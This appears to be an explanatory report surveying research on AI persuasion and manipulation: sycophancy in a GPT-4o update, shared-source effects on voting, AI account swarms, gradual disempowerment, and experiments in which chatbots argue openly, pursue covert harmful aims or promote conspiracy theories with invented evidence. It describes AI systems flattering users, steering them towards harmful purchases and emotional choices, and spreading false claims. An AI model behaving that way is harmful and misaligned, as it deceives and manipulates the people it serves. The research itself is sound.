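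The new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. The case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because several changes happened at once and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

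Later work disagrees about where sycophancy comes from. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) concludes that people's preferences already favour sycophancy to some extent, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of training on human preferences, amplifies this. Its mathematical analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, but sycophancy also moved in the predicted direction in the paper's experiments. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks sycophancy across every saved version of models whose whole training process is public. It finds that sycophancy arises mainly before preference training, in the two stages when models learn to predict text and to imitate good answers.

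These findings are compatible if the early stages of training create most of the sycophancy and preference training sometimes adds to it. Carroll and colleagues had already listed imitation of manipulative human writing as a separate route to manipulation. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) finds that training for warmth also increases sycophancy, so a developer's choice of personality matters too. Removing the thumbs-up button would therefore probably not solve the problem. However, none of this later work shows that the targeted manipulation in the simulations also begins in the early stages.

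Even a very sycophantic chatbot might have little effect on an election result, because it agrees with left-wing and right-wing users alike. It could make both groups more certain and less willing to compromise without changing the vote totals much. It would push most users the same way only where most of them like hearing the same thing, for example that a popular tax cut will pay for itself.

### Why a shared source matters more than many separate ones

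In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose that a vote has a right answer, that each voter finds it with probability p, and that voters make their mistakes independently. With 1,001 voters, at least 501 must be right, so the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(1001, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(1001 − k), summed from k = 501 to 1001,

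where C(1001, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 1,001. If p is 51%, the majority is right about 74% of the time. Now suppose that everyone consults the same chatbot, and a slanted answer lowers each voter's chance to 49%. The majority is then right only about 26% of the time. On average, just 20 of the 1,001 voters have gone from right to wrong.

A shared source can make majority decisions less accurate even if the source isn't biased on average. Suppose each source is equally likely to raise its users' chance of being right from 51% to 53% or to lower it to 49%. The table shows how often the majority is right, depending on how many sources the voters use.

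| Voters' sources | 1,001 voters | 100,001 voters |
|---|---|---|
| A separate source for each voter | 74% | Nearly 100% |
| Three sources, each used by a third of voters | 69% | 87% |
| One source for everyone | 62% | 50% |

Adding voters makes a majority more reliable when they use separate sources, because their errors average out. It doesn't help when everyone uses the same source, because they all share its error. A large electorate will then almost certainly be right if the source is good and wrong if it is bad. If the source is equally likely to be either, the electorate's decision is no more reliable than a coin toss.

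These numbers depend on a nearly even contest. If voters started with a 60% chance of being right and the chatbot lowered it to 58%, the majority would still be right almost every time. Real voters also share newspapers, parties and friends, so their errors would not be independent even without the chatbot. Many votes depend on values and have no right answer, although a source could still lead people to choose something they would reject with fuller information.

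Chatbots expose many people to the same influence. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality could not suit all of the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who developed ideas with ChatGPT came up with ideas more similar to one another's than people who used a different creativity tool. Each person's own ideas remained just as varied, so nobody could have noticed the effect from their own list alone. Rival chatbots may also be less independent than they seem, since developers train them on much of the same text. Researchers have begun to simulate how small biases spread through a social network when AI rewrites its messages.

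An AI could influence some collective decisions through a small group of people. If a few hundred legislators and their staff rely on the same assistant to summarise a bill, a consistent omission in its summaries could affect the law without changing public opinion.

### Better persuasion tools, and rivals who also have them

Some AI safety researchers argued before ChatGPT existed that AI could make persuasion a much stronger force in society. Political campaigners learn slowly from polls and election results, but an AI system talking with millions of people could collect evidence every day about which arguments work on whom.

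Friends and partners probably influence people's important beliefs much more than campaign messages do, but each of them can spend time with only a few people. An AI companion or assistant that has won its users' trust doesn't have this limit. Political and religious movements could use such systems to keep and recruit members. Fewer people would then leave a movement, and beliefs would change less as they passed from one person to the next. Society would probably end up with fewer and more rigid ideologies, and be less able to recognise and solve its problems. Even a gradual decline in that ability would matter, so the argument doesn't depend on anything like mind control.

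The strongest reply is that rivals will have the same tools. If two parties' chatbots each reach every voter and shift support four points toward their own party, the shifts cancel out. Gentzkow and Kamenica showed that, under certain conditions, competition between persuaders can leave people better informed.

Opposing shifts cancel out only if both sides have similar reach and skill. If one party's chatbot moves 60% of voters by four points and the other's moves the remaining 40% by four points the opposite way, the average shift is still 0.8 points towards the first party, which could decide a close election. Schroeder and colleagues add that honest groups are at a disadvantage because they can't use deception or impersonation, and online platforms often reward outrage more than civil argument.

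Competition protects better against people who use AI to push an agenda than against developers who slant their assistants. Opposing campaigns can each buy advertisements and run chatbots, but an opponent cannot reply inside someone's conversation with a slanted assistant. To hear another side, that person would have to consult a second assistant with a different slant.

### Manufactured agreement and limited attention

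Schroeder and colleagues are concerned about swarms of AI agents that post as people. The agents keep the same identities over time, coordinate towards a shared goal, adapt to responses and need little human oversight. Earlier networks of automated accounts could often be detected because they posted the same text at the same time. A swarm could vary its wording and timing, join several communities and make one operator's opinion look like agreement among unconnected people.

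People often treat agreement as evidence, and it can be good evidence. Suppose someone thinks a rumour is as likely to be true as false. Ten strangers, each right 60% of the time, then independently post from their own accounts that it is true. Each post multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, so all ten multiply the odds by about 58 and raise the probability to 98%. If all ten accounts repeat one stranger's judgment, the probability should rise only to 60%. If one operator runs all the accounts and would have posted the rumour whether or not it was true, the posts provide no evidence and the probability should stay at 50%. A person who mistakes copied or planted posts for independent ones will become far too confident, even if the rest of their reasoning is correct.

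A swarm's main obstacle is getting people's attention. During the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues respond that human operators were expensive and could not test and adjust their messages quickly enough, and that AI removes these limits. AI does make posts cheaper to produce, but people have no more time to read them, and every other campaign gets the same savings. A swarm would have an advantage only if it were also better at getting attention, for example by having its accounts spend months as helpful members of a local group.

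Platforms may also act against swarms if users start to leave, but their incentive is weak because fake accounts raise the activity figures that advertising revenue depends on.

Some of the possible harms don't require persuasion. Thousands of coordinated accounts could harass a journalist or candidate until they withdrew from public life. The public's limited attention would constrain harassment less than persuasion, since harassment has to reach only its target. If people came to believe that most online speech was fake, they might also stop listening to one another. Some operators might be happy to get caught, since exposure would encourage that belief.

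### Gradual loss of influence, and the forces that could oppose it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument, of which manipulation is only a part. They observe that people keep governments and markets responsive partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. They consider it at least as important that states and companies need people. Governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate.

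If AI does most of this work, governments will have less reason to satisfy their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers. Elections could continue, but politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and voters might struggle to understand those laws. Companies that profited from AI could use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. AI systems that exploit psychological weaknesses would make it harder for people to organise against the change. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their influence without any system planning to take it.

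Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out opposition, so the account's feedback loops all make the problem worse. People have argued over new technologies, organised against them and used them differently in different countries. They also tend to push back when they feel pressured, which psychologists call reactance. Jedlička doesn't expect a peaceful outcome, and thinks conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI could itself be among the most serious disruptions.

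Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of the objection, arguing that competition will eventually displace governments and companies that resist. They also warn that solving the problem in one area can move it to another. For instance, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, those people become more dependent on the state. Jedlička makes a smooth slide into powerlessness look unlikely, but he doesn't show that the opposition would win. The opposition would need people who can notice what is happening and agree on what to do, and manipulation would undermine both abilities.

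AI could strengthen that opposition if it informed people better than the advocacy it replaced. Someone who would otherwise see only leaflets and partisan videos may learn more from a chatbot, even one with a moderate slant. Ghosh and colleagues cite research suggesting that people resist opposing views less when they come from a chatbot, because they consider it less biased and less intent on persuading them. Early evidence suggests this can reduce hostility towards the other side. If a shared source raised each of the 1,001 voters' chance of being right from 51% to 53%, their majority would be right 97% of the time.

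People get more from a good source when they trust it, but that trust also makes it easier for a slanted source to mislead them. A chatbot might improve voters' judgment on nine issues out of ten and mislead all of them on the tenth. That could still be better than the media it replaced, unless somebody can choose the issue on which it misleads them.

### Which premises researchers can test

Researchers can test several steps in these arguments directly:

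- **Approval and manipulation:** Developers could train two versions of a model, one with users' ratings and one without, and compare how they treat real people. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that such a test should examine vulnerable users separately, because an average across everyone could hide the harm.
- **Shared errors:** Asking the major chatbots the same factual questions would reveal whether they make the same mistakes. Finding out whether their users' opinions become more alike takes longer and needs a comparison group.
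- **Cancellation:** An experiment can give people one chatbot, or two that argue opposite sides, and measure how much of the effect remains. It can also let people choose, since many may never consult the opposing one.
- **Attention:** Platforms' records can show how many people see a campaign's posts and how unevenly the views are spread.
- **Better information:** Researchers can compare what people know after using a chatbot with what they know after seeing the campaign material they would otherwise have seen.

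The long-run claims are harder to test. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the share of widely read material that they produce. If these shares rose, it would mean that people were doing less of the work, but not that governments had stopped responding to the public. Researchers could test responsiveness by checking whether policy still changes when public opinion does, but only after AI has taken over much more of what governments do. No experiment can establish in advance that a loss of public influence would be permanent.

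## Experiments with chatbots that openly argue a case

In the largest experiments on overt persuasion, chatbots shifted people's views by an average of under 2 to about 16 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The smallest shift was among some Americans choosing a president, and the largest was among British people discussing policy with a chatbot set up to be as persuasive as possible. Most of this evidence comes from three studies, which also suggest why chatbots persuade and how long the effect lasts.

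### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, compared 19 models in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. The researchers picked a political position for each person from a politically balanced set of 707. Participants rated how far they agreed with the position before and after discussing it with a chatbot that tried to win them over to it. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

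Talking to GPT-4o moved people nearly 3 points further than reading a 200-word message it had written, which moved them by 6.1 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but its sample was much smaller, so it could more easily have missed a difference of this size.

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the models and their instructions:

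| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's original training | +1.6 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | +2.3 |
| Sending the most promising of at least 12 draft replies: freely available models | +2.3 |
| The same method: leading commercial models | +0.6 |
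| Training on 9,000 conversations that had persuaded people | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Information about the person | +0.4 |

Model size, measured by the computing power used in the original training, matters less than one might expect. Each tenfold increase adds about the same amount:

gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(new computing power / old computing power)

A model trained with 100 times the computing power of the leading models of 2025 would therefore gain only about 3.2 points. OpenAI achieved a slightly larger gain between two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, by changing the later stages of training.

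The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted several replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This made a small Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign or government with modest resources could therefore avoid the safeguards on commercial models by adapting a free one.

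Personal information did little to make the model more persuasive. The researchers tried giving it a person's initial opinion and reasons, and training it on details such as age and party, but no method added more than a point. This is evidence against the idea that messages tailored to each voter are far more powerful than ordinary ones, a fear that spread after reports about the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from tailoring.

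Psychological techniques did not help much. Recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could, and so did deep canvassing, a doorstep method based on listening and exchanging experiences. Human canvassers may be better at these techniques than chatbots, so the result doesn't show that the techniques are weak in general.

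The researchers estimated that combining the most effective choices would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who disagreed at first.

### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had an LLM with web access check 466,769 of the chatbots' claims, after confirming that its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the more persuasive set-ups were usually less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.

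In the most persuasive set-ups, chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. Across all set-ups, they averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive set-ups therefore produced about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one overall.

David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects that a chatbot pressed for more and more facts runs out of true claims and starts inventing false ones. On this explanation, the falsehoods are a side effect of making so many claims and do not themselves make the chatbot more persuasive. The researchers tested this by telling one model to use made-up information. It became no more persuasive, but the test was weak because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

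### Elections in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), on which Rand was also a senior author, reports experiments run during real campaigns. About two months before the 2024 American election, the researchers recruited 2,306 people and randomly assigned each to a chatbot promoting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, for a conversation of three rounds of messages. They instructed the model to be positive, respectful and fact-based, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* They then ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before those countries' 2025 elections.

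Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* instead reports that the pro-Trump chatbot produced the larger shift in the US. Waldron's version is probably right, because figures on vote switching also show a larger effect for the pro-Harris chatbot.

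Those figures come from what people said they would do, not from actual votes. Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* quotes a report that one in 21 people who had not planned to vote for Harris said they would after talking to a chatbot that argued for her. For Trump, the figure was one in 35. The average is about one in 26, close to the one in 25 that Rand gives in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. He puts the figure for Canada and Poland at about one in 10.

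Most Americans in the experiment thus kept their candidate. Lisa Argyle, who wrote a commentary on the research, told Science News that the chatbot makes people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate. Even so, if most voters had such a conversation with only one side's chatbot, one in 25 switching would be enough to decide many close elections.

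The effect seems to depend on how settled people's opinions are. It reached double digits in another of the experiments, in which about 500 people discussed a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics changed their opinions most. Ordinary campaigns also influence votes on ballot measures more than choices between well-known candidates.

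Facts were again important, since chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers prevented them from using facts. Discussing a candidate's policies also worked better than discussing personality. But in all three countries, chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones. A company could therefore give both sides' chatbots the same instruction to be truthful and still misinform one side's audience more.

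Waldron describes the shift among Trump voters as roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 campaigns, but that compares separate experiments from different years. Chen and colleagues tested chatbots and advertisements in the same experiment, on three policy issues, and found them about equally persuasive. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. Their advertisements lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, which matters to a campaign competing for attention.

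### Chatbots against champion debaters

Beating a skilled person who can answer back is harder than matching an advertisement. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could do this in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with either an AI or a human persuader, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuaders argued openly, but the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

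Most of the human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, which gave them good reason to try hard. The debaters also chose the topics for everyone.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
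| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours studying the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The comparison between the AI and the coached debaters uses only conversations from the same experiment. In those conversations, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before they were coached. The coaching tool let them question the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After coaching, they made 54% more factual claims, but their 1.0-point gain in persuasion was not statistically significant.

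A few people might be more persuasive than the AI even if humans on average are not, so the researchers estimated each persuader's effect separately. The best human, a coached debater, had an effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Among people who had opposed the proposal they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

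The set-up put the humans at some disadvantage. They couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply, as a professional working from a script might. They were also all strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. A friend, a family doctor or a canvasser speaking face to face might do better.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pools experiments that directly compared persuasive messages written by LLMs and by humans, and finds the two about equally persuasive. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. This earlier finding seems to contradict these results, but the newer experiments used stronger models. They also tested live conversation, where fast writing gives an advantage that it doesn't give when a reader sees only the finished message.

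### Slowing the AI to human speed

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI's replies about as short and slow as the debaters'. With those replies, the AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared (the 95% confidence interval for the difference was −1.7 to 1.6).

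Conversations with the slowed AI had about as many turns as those with the normal one, so longer conversations do not explain the difference. The slowed AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the normal one. People rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned almost 12 points lower. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much.

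### The claim density account

These results suggest that chatbots persuade largely because their messages contain so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI conversations, and found that the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups. It predicted persuasion better than word count did. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders.

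The 2025 experiments point the same way. Across the different instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each extra claim went with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The effect probably gets smaller as claims accumulate. At 0.3 points each, the 25 extra claims that the AI made at full speed should have added 7.5 points, but it was only 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed version. Going from 12 claims to 37 means doubling the number about 1.6 times, so each doubling added roughly 2.6 points:

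4.2 / log₂(37/12) ≈ 2.6

At that rate, the coached debaters' 54% increase should have gained them about 1.6 points. The measured gain of 1.0 points (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5) is compatible with that. Coaching may have failed because humans can't type enough claims.

The evidence is not conclusive. Slowing the AI changed the length of its messages, the waiting time and the number of claims at once, and also made the AI seem more human. The comparison between groups has a similar weakness, because groups that make more claims may differ in other ways. An experiment that varied only the number of claims would give better evidence.

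The data also don't show why more claims would persuade. Each claim might persuade people a little more. A longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. Or people might take the list's length as a sign of a strong case without evaluating the claims, as some students did in Petty and Cacioppo's experiment with three or nine arguments.

### Manipulation, information or overload

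If chatbots persuade mainly with facts, that is in some ways good news. Political scientist Ethan Porter told Scientific American that the 2025 studies show people do not simply reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs. An audience that responds more to evidence than to emotional appeals resembles Kamenica and Gentzkow's careful judge more than a victim of trickery. It may not matter much whether people know they are talking to an AI. Waldron describes related work in which talking to a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, even if they thought it was a human expert.

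People in the experiments were very poor at noticing errors. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that their partner had made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and just as strongly with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. These are correlations, since the researchers did not randomise which claims were false, but they suggest that people do not reliably check what they hear. The topics were policy questions, on which a false figure can sound plausible, so people may be better at rejecting errors about their own work or neighbourhood.

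Rand points out that an argument made entirely of accurate claims can still mislead by what it leaves out. For example, someone who hears 37 points in favour of a policy doesn't learn how many points there are against it.

Another possibility is overload, since long messages that arrive instantly may give people less chance to think of objections. However, nobody had to answer immediately. The conversation ended only after four minutes of inactivity, which is enough time to read 294 words several times, though perhaps not to check a dozen claims. Psychologists also expect opinions formed without much thought to fade faster. The AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders' effect, which is some evidence against overload, although the human effect had become too small for a precise comparison. Researchers could test this by sending people the same 37 claims slowly, with time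 to consider each. If the effect shrank, overload would be a likely cause of the AI's persuasiveness.

Whether these experiments show manipulation depends on how the term is defined. Sabour and colleagues reserve it for covert influence, which would exclude a chatbot that openly argues its case. Akbulut and colleagues would include deliberate misrepresentation, even by a persuader whose aim is obvious. Most of the models' false claims in these experiments seem to have been a by-product of having to supply enough facts. A campaign would be harder to excuse if it knew that 30% of its chatbot's claims were inaccurate and used the chatbot anyway because it was persuasive.

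The chatbots' arguments are probably best described as one-sided advocacy that the audience can't adequately check. Whether they still inform people better than ordinary campaign material will depend on the chatbot, because in the 2026 experiments some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

### From opinions to donations

People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested persuasion with real money. They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding how much to give, some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, a newer Anthropic model, and others to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. A control group had a non-political conversation.

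Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The AI was more than three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who did gave more.

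Donating a few pence from an unexpected bonus is very different from donating part of a salary every month. It differs even more from voting, which costs no money but may express a lifelong loyalty. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite their earlier research, in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. For the donation experiment, they had the AI explain what each contribution would achieve. A chatbot that is good at changing opinions may therefore need a different approach to change behaviour.

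### How quickly the effect fades

Much of the influence disappears within weeks, but some of it can last for months.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the original effect left |
|---|---|---|
| British policy issues, 2025, with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| American election, 2024 | 1 month | About a third |
| British policy issues, 2025–26, with several newer models | 5 to 10 months, usually about 10 | 14% |

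If about a third of the 3.9-point shift among Trump voters remained a month later, the effect had shrunk to roughly 1.3 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, presents this remaining effect as an answer to critics who expected it to vanish.

In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their own experiments. About two-thirds of those who had discussed policy (2,782 people) rated the proposals again. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero, and the AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations from a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months.

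The decline seems to slow down. If the effect lost 60% of its strength every month, only 0.01% of it would remain after ten months, not 14%. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues, but it suggests that most of the effect fades early and a small part remains.

The remaining effect is evidence that the original shifts were not just people telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. Those people would have had little reason to give a similar answer ten months later. But if support for a proposal were evenly spread across the scale and a tenth of voters had the conversation, the remaining shift of 1.9 points would change only 0.19% of votes. A campaign would do better to hold its conversations in the last few days before the vote, or to repeat them, though nobody yet knows whether repetition would strengthen the effect or just bore people.

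### Did people stay only because they were paid?

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could leave after two turns and still receive their fixed fee, but they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes on average. In the 2026 policy experiments, people could also stop after the second turn, but the typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Participants therefore had more freedom than suggested by the common objection that people in paid experiments have to keep reading, while voters can close the window.

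Payment therefore does not fully explain why people continued, although some may have felt obliged to do the job properly. It does help explain why they started, as they had signed up for a study and agreed to discuss a topic someone else had chosen. People who would never volunteer for such a conversation might react differently to one. Participants in the election experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in real politics (Nature Asia, 2025).

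Rand considers it hard to get people to engage with a chatbot in the first place. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the need for people to engage voluntarily may be the most important limit on AI persuasion. Field experiments, including one that lasted eight weeks, can test influence in more ordinary conditions.

Because of this limit, a chatbot could change fewer votes than a less persuasive advertisement that reaches more people. Suppose a campaign offers a chatbot to a million voters whose support for a proposal is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If 1% accept and the chatbot moves them by 12.9 points, it changes 1,290 votes, or 190 if only 1.9 points remain by polling day. An advertisement that moves people by just one point but reaches half of the million shortly before the vote changes 5,000. Even with the full 12.9-point effect, the chatbot would need to talk with almost 39,000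 people to match that.

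## Experiments with deception and psychological tactics

When chatbots argue openly, their false claims are mostly a by-product of making so many claims. Other researchers have told models to mislead people or exploit their weaknesses. These models moved many people towards worse choices and false beliefs, but telling the models to use psychological tactics added little to the effect. Lying seems to have helped mainly by letting an AI argue for a false claim about as well as for a true one.

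### A hidden aim, with and without a list of tactics

Sabour and colleagues gave 233 people three imaginary problems each. Participants rated four possible solutions to each problem before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with an assistant based on GPT-4o. About half the participants chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and a website for buying clothes. One option met the needs and budget described, one was probably a scam, one was over budget, and one had a low initial price but led to further payments. The other participants dealt with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work. For these problems, the best option was to tackle the problem actively, and the harmful ones were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

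Chance determined which assistant each person met:

- A neutral assistant tried to help.
- A manipulative assistant secretly promoted one of the harmful options. Its instructions promised 100 points if the person came to prefer that option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one.
- A second manipulative assistant had the same scoring system and a list of eleven tactics from the psychological literature, such as flattery, guilt, false urgency and invented evidence.

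| Share of decisions | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures in the top row. The table instead uses the detailed results, whose categories add up to 100%. Moves to a harmful option include switches from one harmful option to another, so some people counted there had not started with the best choice. Many such moves also happened with the neutral assistant, so the better measure of harm is the gap between the groups, which is about 30 percentage points in both kinds of problem.

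The list of tactics appears to have added nothing, but each group had only about 40 people. Even if each person's three decisions counted as independent, the results would be compatible with the list adding about 11 percentage points.

Sabour and colleagues told both manipulative assistants to consider the person's beliefs, emotions and personality-related weaknesses before choosing a strategy, so even the assistant without the list was more than a plain advocate. They conclude that a hidden aim is enough to cause harm, but they tested a hidden aim combined with instructions to look for weaknesses. A model with both didn't seem to need the list to cause harm.

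The assistant with the list mostly used pleasant tactics. It associated the harmful option with good feelings in 46% of its replies about emotional problems and 30% of those about purchases. It made up information in fewer than 4% of replies.

### Tactics used and minds changed

Akbulut and colleagues measured how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics and how often it changed people's minds, because one does not necessarily predict the other. Their experiments involved 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with a model that had a covert goal, or read one-sided cards on the same subject. The researchers told one version of the model to use specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. They gave another version a covert goal but no such instruction, and told it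 not to deceive people or invent information.

In conversations about policy, 30.3% of replies contained at least one cue when the model had instructions to use them, compared with 8.8% when it did not. If the cues accounted for most of the persuasion, the results should also differ greatly. The table uses the paper's counts to show how many of the people who initially opposed the side favoured by the model or cards switched to it.

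| Subject | One-sided cards | Covert goal | Covert goal and instructions to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues compared the two versions of the model on twelve measures of belief and behaviour. The version instructed to manipulate did better on every one, but only three of the differences were statistically significant, all of them on supplements. The twelve results aren't independent, since the same people contributed to several measures, but they fit a small advantage better than none. That advantage may not have come from the manipulative cues, because the paper describes a ban on deception only for the other version.

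People changed less in policy conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. The cause could run the other way, since a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for testing many correlations at once, so some may be due to chance.

The link between cues and results may also look weaker than it is because the LLM that counted the cues made errors. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but matched human raters on only 57% of difficult ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that developers can't judge a model's influence by counting its tactics, but weaker evidence that the tactics don't work.

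Results also varied by subject and country. On supplements, the model without manipulation instructions did no better than the cards. Participants found it repetitive and rather unhelpful, perhaps because of built-in safeguards on health advice. The cards may also have been harder to beat because they looked like reviews from other users. Indian participants differed significantly from American or British ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and supplements, they were less likely to become firmer in their views but more likely to commit to some action. Most experiments on AI persuasion have used American or British participants, so their results may not hold elsewhere.

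### Arguing for conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasive power of truth and falsehood by having AI systems argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, so that everyone's rating had room to rise or fall. They then randomly assigned the AI to one side. In three of the four experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

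A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it promoted a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it debunked one. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. Neither model was significantly better at promoting than at debunking. OpenAI's safeguards made little visible difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

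Debunking had one advantage that the averages don't show, which is that it produced large changes in belief more often than promotion did. With the unprotected model, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Promotion tended to persuade many people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon theirs.

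Costello and colleagues then repeated the experiment with four models that were among the most advanced at the time. Three of them usually followed the instruction to promote the theory:

| Model | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when debunking | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
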